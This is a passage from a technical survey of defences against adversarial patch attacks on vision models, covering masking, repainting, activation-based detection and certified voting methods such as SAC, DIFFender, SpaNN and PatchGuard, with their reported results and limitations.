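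The guarantee also depends on the defender knowing the patch's shape and including its size in a list of possible sizes. For COCO, Liu and colleagues list squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. They found the result very sensitive to γ, with SAC masking nothing when γ is too low and far too much when it is too high. SAC therefore starts with γ = 0.1 and raises it only until some square qualifies.

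This search weakens the guarantee. Suppose an attacker gets the segmenter to mark only a 75×75 square in the middle of a 100×100 patch. The marked area matches a 75×75 candidate exactly, so the search stops at γ = 0.1 and leaves most of the patch's border exposed. The true error is (10,000 − 5,625) / 10,000, or about 0.44, so covering the whole patch would have required a higher tolerance.

The formula also assumes a single patch. Suppose the segmenter perfectly outlines two separate 100×100 patches. When SAC compares this output with a square covering one patch, the other patch's 10,000 pixels count as wrong. The error is then 1, which is above any tolerance SAC allows, so shape completion returns no mask. For patches of unknown shape, SAC also masks the segmenter's own output. This avoids the failure, but any patch pixels the segmenter missed stay visible. With that setting, a segmenter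 trained on squares still protected strongly against circles, triangles and other shapes.

### Printed patches in the APRICOT dataset

Most of these experiments use patches pasted digitally into images. APRICOT, a public dataset, instead contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real scenes. The patches are designed to make detectors report one of ten kinds of object, so these are appearing attacks. APRICOT originally gave only a box around each patch, and Liu and colleagues added exact outlines.

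They trained a larger segmenter on photographs of 54 patches and tested SAC on 138 photographs of the other six. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the intended object with confidence above 0.30 and its box overlapped the patch at least slightly. SAC reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The patches were designed against other detectors, and the detector tested here already resisted most of them, so the test gives little evidence of how well SAC would work against a printed patch designed for the system in use.

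### Learning a mask from the detector's errors

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, trained a masking network without showing it any outlines. Their defence, APM, puts this network, g, in front of an existing object detector, f. For each pixel g outputs a number between 0 and 1, and APM multiplies the pixel by it. Training looks for the weights ξ of g that achieve

min over ξ of E[ max over p of L( f(x′ ⊙ g(x′; ξ)), y ) ],

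where x′ is the image with patch p and y lists the correct objects. The inner step finds a patch that defeats the mask and the detector together, and the outer step adjusts the mask to reduce the detector's errors. The network learns to darken patches and leave the rest of the picture alone because that is what helps the detector.

On COCO, APM raised YOLOv3's mean AP under attack from 26.1 to 46.8 and lowered its score on clean images only from 52.3 to 52.0. On the INRIA pedestrian images, where every person carried a patch, the undefended detector scored 0.0 under the strongest attack, an adversarially trained one scored 48.6, and one defended by APM scored 88.3. Under a somewhat weaker attack, patches of an unfamiliar size, position or proportion lowered the score with APM from 88.6 to between 81.0 and 82.5. APM took 24 milliseconds per INRIA image on a data-centre graphics card, which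 is fast enough for video.

Chiang, Chan and Wu also tested smooth patches, which avoid the sharp edges that local gradient smoothing detects. On INRIA, these patches lowered the smoothing defence's score from 73.3 to 58.5, but a version of APM trained on both smooth and noisy patches scored about 89 against either kind. On clean images, that version scored only 82.9, compared with 87.4 for the undefended detector.

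For most of the INRIA tests they retrained the detector along with the mask, which may have taught it that a patch marks a person. APM scored 92.2 on images with patches of random noise and 87.8 on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training produced a larger gap, which they attribute to the detector learning this shortcut. They argue that APM avoids the problem because a masked patch contains only zeros, but a black rectangle is still a visible clue. The gap was also smaller, 84.7 against 83.0, when they kept the detector's weights fixed.

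In tests with a printed patch on a pedestrian, APM worked in most cases, though the paper gives no success rate. Its examples of failures include masks that left part of the patch visible, masks that covered so much of the scene that people near the edge went undetected, and patches that overlapped. In some images the detector reported a person who wasn't there.

### Learning from clean images

A defence that models ordinary images doesn't need a representative collection of patches. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes NutNet, which uses a network that learns to reconstruct clean images. If R(x) is the reconstruction of an image x, the error |x − R(x)| should be small for familiar content and large for a patch. NutNet suppresses the regions that the network can't reconstruct, then passes the image to the object detector.

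NutNet doesn't look for a particular kind of patch, so it can address both hiding and appearing attacks. Lin and colleagues tested it on six object detectors without changing the detectors' architecture, and report that it increases running time by only 8%. However, its reconstruction error is a score like those in the previous section, so an attacker who knows the network can look for a harmful patch that it reconstructs well. NutNet may also mistake a rare but harmless object for a patch, because such an object may be hard to reconstruct.

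*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures by removing noise in steps. An earlier defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the whole image and uses such a model to clean it. This works well against faint changes spread over every pixel but badly against patches, because a patch survives a little noise, and enough noise to destroy it also destroys the rest of the scene. With DiffPure, the Inception v3 classifier got only 10.5% of images right under the attack of Brown and colleagues.

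Kang and colleagues noticed that, at a middling level of noise, repeated cleaning reproduced the ordinary parts of the image consistently but gave differing results inside the patch. DIFFender uses these differences to locate it:

M̂ = Binarize( (1/m) Σᵢ (xₐⁱ − x_bⁱ) ).

Here xₐ is a version cleaned with a text prompt such as "adversarial", x_b is a version cleaned with an empty prompt, and m is the number of comparisons, set to 3. Binarising turns the average difference into a mask of zeros and ones. To save time, DIFFender predicts each cleaned version in a single step. It then widens the mask slightly and repaints the area with the same diffusion model, using the full sequence of steps. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), a later version of the work, calls the effect "adversarial anomaly perception".

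DIFFender does use some example patches, because Kang and colleagues tuned its prompts on eight attacked images. Its accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack was 88.3% with the tuned prompts and 76.4% with empty prompts and no tuning. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 on 512 images that it originally classified correctly, with the detected patch either filled with black or repainted. LaVAN is another noisy patch attack, and RHDE looks for the most harmful place to put a realistic sticker.

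| Defence | Clean | Brown et al. | LaVAN | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 39.8 |
| DIFFender, black fill | 86.3 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 48.0 |
| DIFFender, repainting | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 53.5 |

The defence helped least against the realistic stickers, perhaps because they are less unusual to the diffusion model. The attacks approximated gradients through the defence and averaged over its randomness, but they didn't always find the worst case. With another classifier, Swin-S, accuracy was higher under Brown and colleagues' attack (94.5%) than on clean images (93.8%). The difference is only about four images, but the strongest possible attack could not have raised accuracy.

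Kang and colleagues also put stickers on ten kinds of real object. When the objects were viewed head-on, the undefended classifier was right in 28.9% of frames, and DIFFender raised this to 80.9%. At other angles and distances, accuracy with DIFFender was between 73.8% and 77.7%.

### Patches unlike the training examples

High scores on patches seen in training can be misleading. *The Unseen Adversaries* tested this with classifiers that label a whole image as clean or patched, without locating the patch. Ten patches were pasted onto COCO and ImageNet photographs. Two existing networks extracted features from the images, and several simple classifiers were trained on those features. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best pairing of network and classifier was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet.

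The classifiers were then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The best combination, a vision transformer with a linear classifier, averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Its COCO accuracy ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. VGG16 features, which had been best on familiar patches, did worse on new ones. With one training patch and classifier, they gave only 55% accuracy on ImageNet, little better than guessing.

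Camera-like noise that was absent from the classifiers' training data lowered the best combination's performance on unseen patches by another 5 to 6 percentage points. The noise also made the attacks stronger. Against ResNet-50, the average attack success rate rose from 7% with patches alone to about 28–30% with noise added.

Training on a single patch is a severe test, and a detector trained on many varied examples should generalise better. But all ten patches came from one collection, whose creators optimised them against the same three classifiers, so a patch made by another method could be harder to recognise. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reports that its naturalistic patches evaded SAC, which had been trained on noisy ones.

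NAPGuard is a patch detector designed for naturalistic patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that NAPGuard located patches more accurately than the other defences it compared, but that attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. This may be because a defence can stop a patch working without finding every pixel of it, while even a well-placed mask can hide part of the person behind it.

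### Blanking, repainting or raising an alarm

SAC fills the suspect region with black. This loses nothing if the region is a printed patch, because the patch already hides whatever is behind it. If the region is harmless, the vision model loses that part of the scene and receives a black shape that may never have appeared in its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest training the object detector on images with random black blocks so that it handles blacked-out regions better.

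In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, DIFFender reduced Inception v3's accuracy on clean images by 13.7 percentage points with black filling and by 8.6 with repainting. With Swin-S, the losses were 11.3 and 6.2 points. Blanking reduces clean accuracy much less if the defence rarely flags harmless regions, as with SAC, whose clean score on COCO was the same as the undefended detector's. *AntiStyler*, which masks pixels whose style looks random, describes reduced performance on harmless images as a common limitation of earlier defences, along with processing times too long for real-time use.

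Filling the region with its average colour, as in the clustering defence described earlier, keeps its overall brightness and usually leaves a less abrupt edge than filling it with black, but it also erases all the detail inside. *ODDR* (2023) instead simplifies a window around the suspect area, much as PatchBlock does. A harmless object may therefore stay recognisable, but more of a real patch could remain too.

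Repainting gives the vision model a natural-looking picture, but the new content is a guess, which matters more for a car than for a photo classifier. If the defence mistakes a pedestrian's patterned coat for a patch, the generative model might paint plausible road over it, and the detector would have no sign that anything was missing. Blacking out the region instead would show the rest of the system where information is missing. Repainting is also slow, so DIFFender runs the full process only when it finds a suspect region. This saves time on ordinary images but lets an attacker slow the system down by showing it something suspicious.

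A detected patch can also trigger an alarm, which leaves the image unchanged. Ad-YOLO's "patch" box can serve as an alarm, and Liu and colleagues note that SAC's mask could too. A false alarm then deletes nothing, but the system still has to respond to it. At 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises a false alarm about every three seconds on average. A moving car would need either a response that is safe to use that often or a rule that requires several suspicious frames before the car responds, which would delay its reaction to a real patch.

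## Finding a patch from the vision model's own activations

The defences so far mainly examine how a region looks, but another group measures how strongly the vision model responds to it. Most of the classifiers and detectors described above are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. These numbers, called activations, are high where the filter's pattern appears. Deeper layers apply filters to these maps, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns but record position less precisely.

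A small patch that changes the answer has to outweigh the rest of the picture. Suppose a label's score is the average of the values at N positions, and a patch can influence only k of them. To shift the score by Δ, the patch has to shift those k values by an average of

Δ · N / k.

If k is 2% of N, each value has to change by 50 times as much as the score. The defences in this section therefore assume that a successful patch causes unusually strong activations in one place (the over-activation premise). The calculation exaggerates the effect for most networks, because a position in a deep layer usually draws on a large part of the image, so a patch can influence far more than 2% of the positions. Some certified defences use networks that prevent this spread.

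### Pasting the suspect region onto other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used the fact that a reusable sticker has to work in almost any scene. If a region of an image is such a sticker, it should also fool the model when pasted onto other pictures. SentiNet tests this as follows:

1. The model gives the image a label y. SentiNet then cuts the image into many segments, has the model classify each one, and keeps the two most confident labels other than y.
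2. Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's answers, finds the areas that support y. It computes the heatmap ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map in a late layer, αₖ is the average gradient of y's score with respect to that map, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. SentiNet keeps the areas above 15% of the maximum. It also makes two smaller regions by removing the areas that support each of the other labels.
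3. SentiNet pastes each region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the model now labels y.
4. It fills the same region with random noise, pastes it again, and records the model's average confidence.
5. It raises an alarm if these two numbers lie too far outside the range found for clean images.

The noise test is necessary because a large harmless region can also change the model's answer by covering the object underneath. In that case, noise of the same shape would also lower the model's confidence, whereas a small patch filled with noise should have little effect. With three regions and 100 test images, the model has to classify up to 600 additional pictures, although it can process them in batches.

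Chou and colleagues placed the toaster patch on 400 ImageNet images, covering about 25% of each instead of the usual 2%. The patch fooled the classifier VGG16 on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of these attacks, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. They also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the 541 frames that contained it and raised false alarms in 9.8% of the 610 that did not. A majority vote over every ten frames gave the right result throughout both videos.

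SentiNet's steps took about 4.9 seconds in total in Chou and colleagues' implementation. They estimate that a more efficient one would take 2.5 seconds per image, which is still too slow for driving. SentiNet may also miss a patch optimised for a single image, which the standard threat model allows, because such a patch need not fool the model on other images.

### Turning strong activations into a mask

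Z-Mask needs no test images when it runs. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, instead compared each activation h with its usual range on clean images:

z = (h − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that filter. An activation of 11 from a filter with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 has z = 3, meaning that it is three standard deviations above normal.

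Isolated high values of z are common in ordinary images, so Z-Mask looks for whole areas where z is high. It averages z over large windows, then over smaller ones, and multiplies each result by the one before. Averaging over large windows dilutes an isolated high value, while a solid block of high values remains high and its outline gets sharper at each step.

Z-Mask combines the results from several layers into two heatmaps. The shallow heatmap shows the outline of a patch well but also highlights harmless areas. The deep heatmap is blurrier but separates patches from harmless areas better, because strong activations from ordinary objects tended not to carry through to the deeper layers. Z-Mask uses the deep heatmap to select areas of the shallow one, and blacks out those areas of the image only if their average strength exceeds a threshold. The model runs once on each image, and again on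 the masked image if Z-Mask finds something. The method works for object detectors and for segmentation models, which label every pixel. Combining the heatmaps involves only eight fitted parameters, but fitting them requires examples of patches.

### SpaNN: many thresholds instead of one

Themis, another defence, marks a position in the first layer's feature map as important if its activation exceeds a saliency threshold. It then slides a window across the map, covers each window that contains many important positions, and raises an alarm if this changes the model's answer. If the image has two patches, covering one leaves the other active, so the answer may stay wrong and Themis may not raise an alarm.

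*SpaNN* shows why a single threshold is a weak basis for detection. Its developers compared 3,334 clean ImageNet images with versions containing one, two and four patches. At some thresholds the number of important positions separated clean images from attacked ones, and at others the two groups overlapped. An attacker who knows the threshold only has to make the image look normal at that setting. SpaNN instead examines how the pattern changes across many thresholds:

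1. The vision model processes the image once. SpaNN adds up the feature maps of its first convolutional layer to get a single map M.
2. For each of 20 thresholds β = 0, 0.05, …, 0.95, SpaNN makes a binary map that contains a one wherever M is at least β · max(M) and a zero elsewhere.
3. It groups the ones in each binary map with DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm described earlier, linking only directly adjacent positions and ignoring groups of fewer than four.
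4. It records the number of ones, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in the same cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
5. A small network receives the four resulting curves, each with 20 points, and outputs an alarm score between 0 and 1.

SpaNN therefore needs one forward pass of the vision model, however many patches there are. Clustering takes a larger share of the running time as the number of thresholds grows, but accuracy improves little beyond ten thresholds. The output is only an alarm, with no mask or corrected answer.

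The small network learned from images with a single patch. Its developers then tested it on ImageNet against patches made separately for each image. The table gives the percentage of images that each defence correctly identified as clean or attacked, counting only attacks that changed the classifier's label. Guessing would score 50%.

| Defence | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
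| SpaNN | 96.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| Themis | 97.7 | 63.9 | 57.8 |
| Jedi | 89.1 | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| NAPGuard | 69.8 | 75.8 | 88.7 |

*SpaNN* reports that its patch detector was at least 86.13% accurate with one or two patches per object when the vision model was an object detector, and at least 96.64% accurate with one, two or four patches per image when it was a classifier. These minimums cover only successful attacks, and including failed ones lowers them to 84.78% and 96.35%. Detecting failed attacks is an advantage over Themis, which identified only 59% of images correctly when the single patch had not changed the label.

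The object-detection tests used a naturalistic patch that was not in the small network's training data. The patch hid a person from the detector in only about 23% of the INRIA images, so the 90.2% score for successful single-patch attacks was measured on about 66 attacked images and the same number of clean ones.

SpaNN's main practical limitation is that the small network needs retraining for each vision model and type of image, because the curves differ. A version trained without any patches, using random curves as stand-ins for attacks, scored 96.2% against noisy patches on INRIA, compared with 97.6% for the standard version. On the Pascal VOC photographs, it scored only 84.2%, compared with 95.7%.

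### Saliuitl: recovering the answer

The same researchers extended this method from raising alarms to recovering the answer. In 2025, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, in *Saliuitl*, described a defence that repaints the most active areas first:

1. The vision model processes the image. Saliuitl stores its answer and a feature map from a shallow layer.
2. Saliuitl computes SpaNN's four curves, and a small network turns them into an alarm score. If the score is below a chosen level, Saliuitl returns the stored answer.
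3. Otherwise, it starts with the highest threshold and marks the clusters of activations above it. It repaints the corresponding pixels by extending the surrounding colours smoothly into the gap.
4. The vision model processes the repainted image. If it gives a new label or reports a new object, Saliuitl updates the answer.
5. Saliuitl moves to the next lower threshold, which enlarges the repainted area, and repeats steps 3 and 4. It stops once the marked area covers at least half the image or no thresholds remain. For a classifier, it also stops as soon as the label changes.

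An image that isn't flagged as suspicious takes one forward pass. With 20 thresholds, a flagged image takes between 2 and 21 passes. The repainted area follows the clusters, so Saliuitl doesn't need the patch to be square or the only one in the image.

The first percentage in each table cell is the share of successful attacks for which Saliuitl restored the model's original output. The second is the share of clean images for which it spoiled the output.

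| Attack | INRIA | Pascal VOC | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 59.1 / 1.5 | 54.0 / 2.9 | 88.7 / 0.7 | 97.4 / 0.1 |
| Two patches | 38.7 / 0.0 | 53.8 / 1.3 | 85.4 / 0.6 | 97.9 / 0.1 |
| Four patches | – | – | 84.4 / 0.9 | 97.5 / 0.0 |
| Triangular patch | 47.4 / 5.3 | 42.4 / 3.5 | 50.7 / 6.1 | 85.7 / 0.0 |
| Multi-object attack | 47.5 / 0.0 | 39.6 / 1.0 | – | – |

Extra patches barely affect Saliuitl's classification results, whereas Themis restored 92.9% of ImageNet answers with one patch but only 17.9% with two. Triangular patches are harder for Saliuitl. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect this is because convolutional filters are square.

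Saliuitl is weaker on object detection (INRIA and Pascal VOC). SpaNN's accuracy against the same patch on INRIA was about 90%, so many of Saliuitl's failures probably come from removing the patch rather than detecting it. After a single-patch attack, the certified defence ObjectSeeker restored 65.2% of INRIA detections and Saliuitl restored 59.1%, but ObjectSeeker also reported many duplicate or non-existent objects.

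All the figures for Saliuitl are somewhat optimistic because Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried 100 alarm levels for each kind of attack and reported the best result. They tuned the competing defences too. A deployed system would need a single alarm level that suits attacks its developers haven't seen.

### Can a patch keep activations low and still work?

An attacker who knows about these defences can look for a patch that fools the model without causing unusual activations. Chou and colleagues tested this against SentiNet by generating patches meant to both change the label and shrink the Grad-CAM heatmap. They varied the weight given to each aim and tested 4,000 images at each setting. At the best setting, patches achieved both aims in about 10% of cases on average. But when a patch covered more than about 35% of the image, making it partly transparent let it evade SentiNet while still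 fooling the model 90% of the time.

Rossolini and colleagues also made patches with a penalty on strong activations, and found that patches with weaker activations tended to do less harm. They report that this is why Z-Mask withstands attacks designed against it.

The adaptive attack on SpaNN looked for the patch p that minimises

(1 − γ) · L(p) + γ · S(p),

where L is low when the patch hides people well, S is SpaNN's average alarm score, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. *SpaNN*'s developers made five patches at each of seven values of γ, from 0 to 0.95. As γ rose, SpaNN detected fewer of the patches, but the patches lost their power to hide people even faster. Saliuitl's developers ran a similar test with a similar result. (Their printed formula rewards a high alarm score, which is presumably a slip.)

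These results only weakly support the premise. SpaNN's thresholds and clustering have no usable derivatives, and the paper doesn't explain how its attack obtained gradients through them. If the attack approximated them poorly, it could have missed patches that are both harmful and hard to detect. The attack on Saliuitl targeted only the alarm, but the recovery stage could also be attacked. For a classifier, Saliuitl accepts the first new label that appears, so an attacker could try to design a patch that produces a second wrong label once its most active part is removed.

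SpaNN and Saliuitl both use a shallow layer, where filters respond mostly to edges and colours. A high activation there shows that a region is visually busy, but not that it controls the answer, as the premise requires. Both methods are therefore closer than SentiNet to the texture scores described earlier. The patches optimised against SpaNN also got past Jedi, which measures entropy, more often than Jedi's own adaptive tests had suggested. A smooth patch that becomes influential only in deeper layers would be a harder test of SpaNN and Saliuitl.

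### Moving from convolutional networks to transformers

All four defences were tested on convolutional networks, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work. The premise that strong activations mark a patch's location may hold only in part for transformers. A transformer cuts the image into squares, and each layer lets every square exchange information with all the others. A patch can therefore affect the values for distant squares in early layers, so strong activations in deeper layers need not mark its location. That would be a particular problem for Z-Mask, which relies on its deep heatmap to rule out harmless areas.

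Before the squares exchange information, their positions are still reliable, but the grid is coarse. With 16×16-pixel squares, a common choice, a 224×224 image has only 196 positions, and a 32×32 patch touches between four and nine of them. In the first layer of ResNet-50, the same patch covers about 256. SpaNN's clustering ignores groups of fewer than four positions, so a transformer's grid would give it very little information about a patch's shape. A developer could run a small convolutional network alongside the transformer just to detect patches, but its activations would show that network's response to a patch, which may differ from the transformer's.

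## Voting over tiles: limiting how many votes a patch can change

The defences described so far have to find the patch, and an attacker can try to make it harder to find. The voting approach introduced earlier works without the defender knowing where the patch is. The model classifies each piece of the image separately, and each classification counts as a vote. The guarantee depends on how many votes a patch can change.

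### How large the lead has to be

Let n_c be the number of tiles that vote for label c, and let Δ be the largest number of tiles that a patch can touch. In the worst case, the attacker takes Δ votes from the leading label c and gives all of them to the runner-up c′. The leader still wins if

n_c − Δ > n_c′ + Δ, or equivalently n_c − n_c′ > 2Δ.

Nothing here depends on what the patch looks like, so a single count of the votes covers every possible content.

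A 224×224 image divides into 196 tiles of 16×16 pixels. A 32×32 patch that lines up with the grid covers four tiles, but one that is slightly out of line both horizontally and vertically overlaps nine. Δ is therefore 9, and the lead must be at least 19 votes. A vote of 108 to 88 is safe because the worst attack leaves it at 99 to 97, but an attack could turn a vote of 107 to 89 into a tie at 98.

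The pieces can also overlap. Several methods use vertical bands that run the full height of the image. A band 19 pixels wide can start at any of the 224 columns if bands that run off the right edge continue on the left, which gives 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide touches

Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50

of these bands, so the lead must exceed 100. A vote of 165 to 59 passes, with a lead of 106, and the worst attack leaves 115 to 109. A vote of 160 to 64 fails, because an attack could turn it into 110 to 114.

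The patch can change 22% of the votes with bands and less than 5% with tiles. However, each band contains 4,256 pixels and each tile only 256, so a band's vote is much more likely to be right.

The number of votes a patch can change also depends on its shape. A strip 4 pixels high and as wide as the image covers less than 2% of the pixels, but it touches every vertical band, so no lead would be large enough. The same strip touches at most 28 of the 196 tiles, so a lead of 57 votes would be safe. Two separate 32×32 patches can touch 100 bands, which would require a lead of more than 200 of the 224 votes.

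The proof holds only if the model classifies each piece separately, so it does not apply to an ordinary vision transformer, which exchanges information between squares of the image.

The 2Δ rule can be too cautious, because it assumes that every tile the patch touches had voted for the leader. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give an example with eleven votes in a row,

C C W C C W C C W C C,

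where C is correct, W is wrong, and a patch can change any three neighbouring votes. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 2 × 3 = 6, so the rule fails. But any three neighbours include a W, so the attacker can convert at most two correct votes, and C still wins by 6 to 5. To take advantage of this, a defender can go through the patch positions one by one, give the rival all the votes that the patch touches, and check whether the leader still wins on the rest. This takes more counting, but the model doesn't have to classify anything again.

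### The earlier certificate from interval bounds

The first certificate against patches did not use votes. As described earlier, Chiang and colleagues let the pixels inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and follow the resulting ranges through the network. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the values in one layer, and W contains the weights leading to the next, the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the next layer's bounds as

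l′ = W₊ l + W₋ u and u′ = W₊ u + W₋ l,

where W₊ keeps only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. The bounds swap places for negative weights because a high input then lowers the output.

These bounds are valid but can be far too wide, because the calculation treats the values in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two values both equal the same pixel, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer, until the ranges for different labels overlap and the certificate fails.

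Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on the worst-case outputs computed from the bounds, so that it learned weights that keep the bounds tight. This made training slow and reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images in ten classes, their best model had a certified accuracy of 30.3% against a 5×5 patch and a clean accuracy of only 47.8%. The defender also needs separate bounds for every patch position, and the number of positions rises from 784 here to the 37,249 calculated earlier for a larger image. Chiang and colleagues thought the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

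### Voting over every band

Levine and Feizi developed the vote over bands in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), starting from their earlier defence against attackers who can change a limited number of scattered pixels. That defence classifies the image many times with a network, each time using only a random selection of pixels, and takes the most common answer.

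Scattered pixels are a poor choice against a patch because one of them is likely to land on it. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four random pixels include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block touches the patch only 25% of the time. Neighbouring pixels also give the network more information about the object than scattered ones.

Another advantage of blocks and bands is that there are few of them. In a 28×28 image of a handwritten digit, there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels, so the earlier defence could only sample them, and its guarantee held only with high probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 vertical bands of a given width, so the network can classify them all and the certificate is exact. In validation tests on CIFAR-10, using every band instead of a sample raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

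The network receives the rest of the image as a blank value that differs from every real colour. It votes for every label that scores above a threshold, so it may vote for several labels or abstain. On handwritten digits, where many bands are all black, this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference.

With bands 4 pixels wide, de-randomized smoothing reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 5×5 patch. The patch can touch Δ = 8 of the 32 bands, so a certified label needs a lead of about 16 votes. Training took 2.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15.4 hours for the interval-bound model. The best band width hardly depended on patch size, so one trained network can provide certificates for several sizes by changing Δ. On handwritten digits, the interval-bound method certified 60.4% of images, compared with 52.4%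 for de-randomized smoothing.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested a 42×42 patch on 299×299 images, again about 2% of the pixels. On 1,000 images, clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy was 13.9%. Local gradient smoothing had about the same accuracy as that certified figure under the informed attack described earlier, but without a guarantee. Its clean accuracy is much higher, at about 71%.

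The guarantee doesn't cover faint changes across the whole image, because these affect every band. When Levine and Feizi tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, their classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one.

Wan-Yi Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed voting over randomly placed crops instead of bands, and the same margin argument applies. A c×c crop can overlap an m×m patch in at most (m + c − 1)² positions, and dividing this by the number of possible positions bounds the share of votes the patch can change. For a 64×64 crop and a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, that share is at most 95² / 161², or about 35%. If the defence samples crops at random, it also has to allow for samples in which a larger share of crops touches the patch. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes random-crop voting as performing similarly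 to de-randomized smoothing, with better guarantees against an attacker's most damaging transformations of the patch.

### Getting all the votes in one pass

Classifying hundreds of bands takes hundreds of runs of the network. A network that makes many local predictions in a single run, each based on a small part of the image, needs less computation. An internal feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, the receptive field in the last layer is 483×483 pixels, larger than the image. *PatchGuard* reports an attack on this network on ImageNet with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. The attack raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong for 99.9% of images.

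BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which many of the 3×3 filters are replaced with 1×1 filters, which don't mix neighbouring positions. One variant, BagNet-17, has receptive fields of 17×17 pixels spaced 8 pixels apart, so a 224×224 image gives 26×26 = 676 local predictions. If p is the width of the patch, r that of the receptive field and s the spacing, the patch affects at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉ = ⌈(32 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 6

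positions in each direction, or 36 of the 676. BagNet-17 takes about as long to run as ResNet-50.

Small receptive fields alone give no guarantee. BagNet averages local scores that have no upper limit, so a patch could produce a few scores large enough to outweigh all the others. Clipped BagNet, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), maps each score u to between −1 and 1 with the function tanh(0.05u − 1). A score of 20 becomes 0, and a score of 1,000 becomes almost exactly 1. A patch that affects k positions can then add or subtract at most 2k from the difference between two labels' total scores. The patch therefore can't change the prediction if the leading label is ahead by more than 2k on the positions the patch doesn't touch.

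Clipped BagNet still counts the patch's scores, though it limits them. PatchGuard tries to remove them, using a step called robust masking:

1. It sets negative scores to zero, so that the patch can't use them to argue against the correct label.
2. For each label, it slides a window over the map of that label's scores and finds the position where the total is highest. The window is large enough to cover every position that a patch can affect.
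3. It deletes the scores in that window and adds up the rest.
4. It returns the label with the highest remaining total.

The proof has two parts. First, let t be a wrong label's total outside the area the patch affects, and e the total the attacker creates inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the highest total, e′. The patch's own window is one of the candidates, so e′ ≥ e, and what remains is

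t + e − e′ ≤ t.

Very large scores therefore don't help the attacker. Second, an attacker can at most erase the correct label's scores in the affected area. PatchGuard then also masks the label's highest-scoring remaining window. An image is certified if the correct label would still win after both losses, wherever the patch is. In the example with eleven votes, masking changes the worst result from 6–5 to 4–2.

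PatchGuard deletes part of the evidence even from clean images, but this lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Most of these images contain enough other evidence to be classified correctly.

Against a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 had 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy on the full ImageNet, and 86.7% and 95.0% on ImageNette. During training, Xiang and colleagues hid the strongest window of evidence for the correct label, which taught the network to spread its evidence more widely. Without this, certified accuracy on ImageNet was about half as high, at 13.3%.

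The window has to be at least as large as the area that the patch affects. Salman and colleagues call the guarantee brittle because a window chosen for one patch size certifies no images against larger patches. The defender can choose a larger window to be safe, and on ImageNette this reduces accuracy only slightly. A window sized for a 4.5% patch lowers certified accuracy against a 1% patch from 89.0% to 86.0%. The drop is larger on CIFAR-10, where using a window for a 6.2% patch instead of a 0.4% patch lowers certified accuracy against the smaller patch from 63.8% to 52.8%.

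BagCert, by Metzen and Yatsura (2021), also modifies BagNet. It builds the vote into the network and trains the whole system to maximise the certified margin, instead of adding a certificate to a network trained for another objective. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes BagCert as checking each patch position separately, as in the more precise count above.

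### Vision transformers as voters

Salman and colleagues kept the vote over bands but replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer. Unlike a transformer, a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant pixels, so it uses much of its computation on the blank area around a band.

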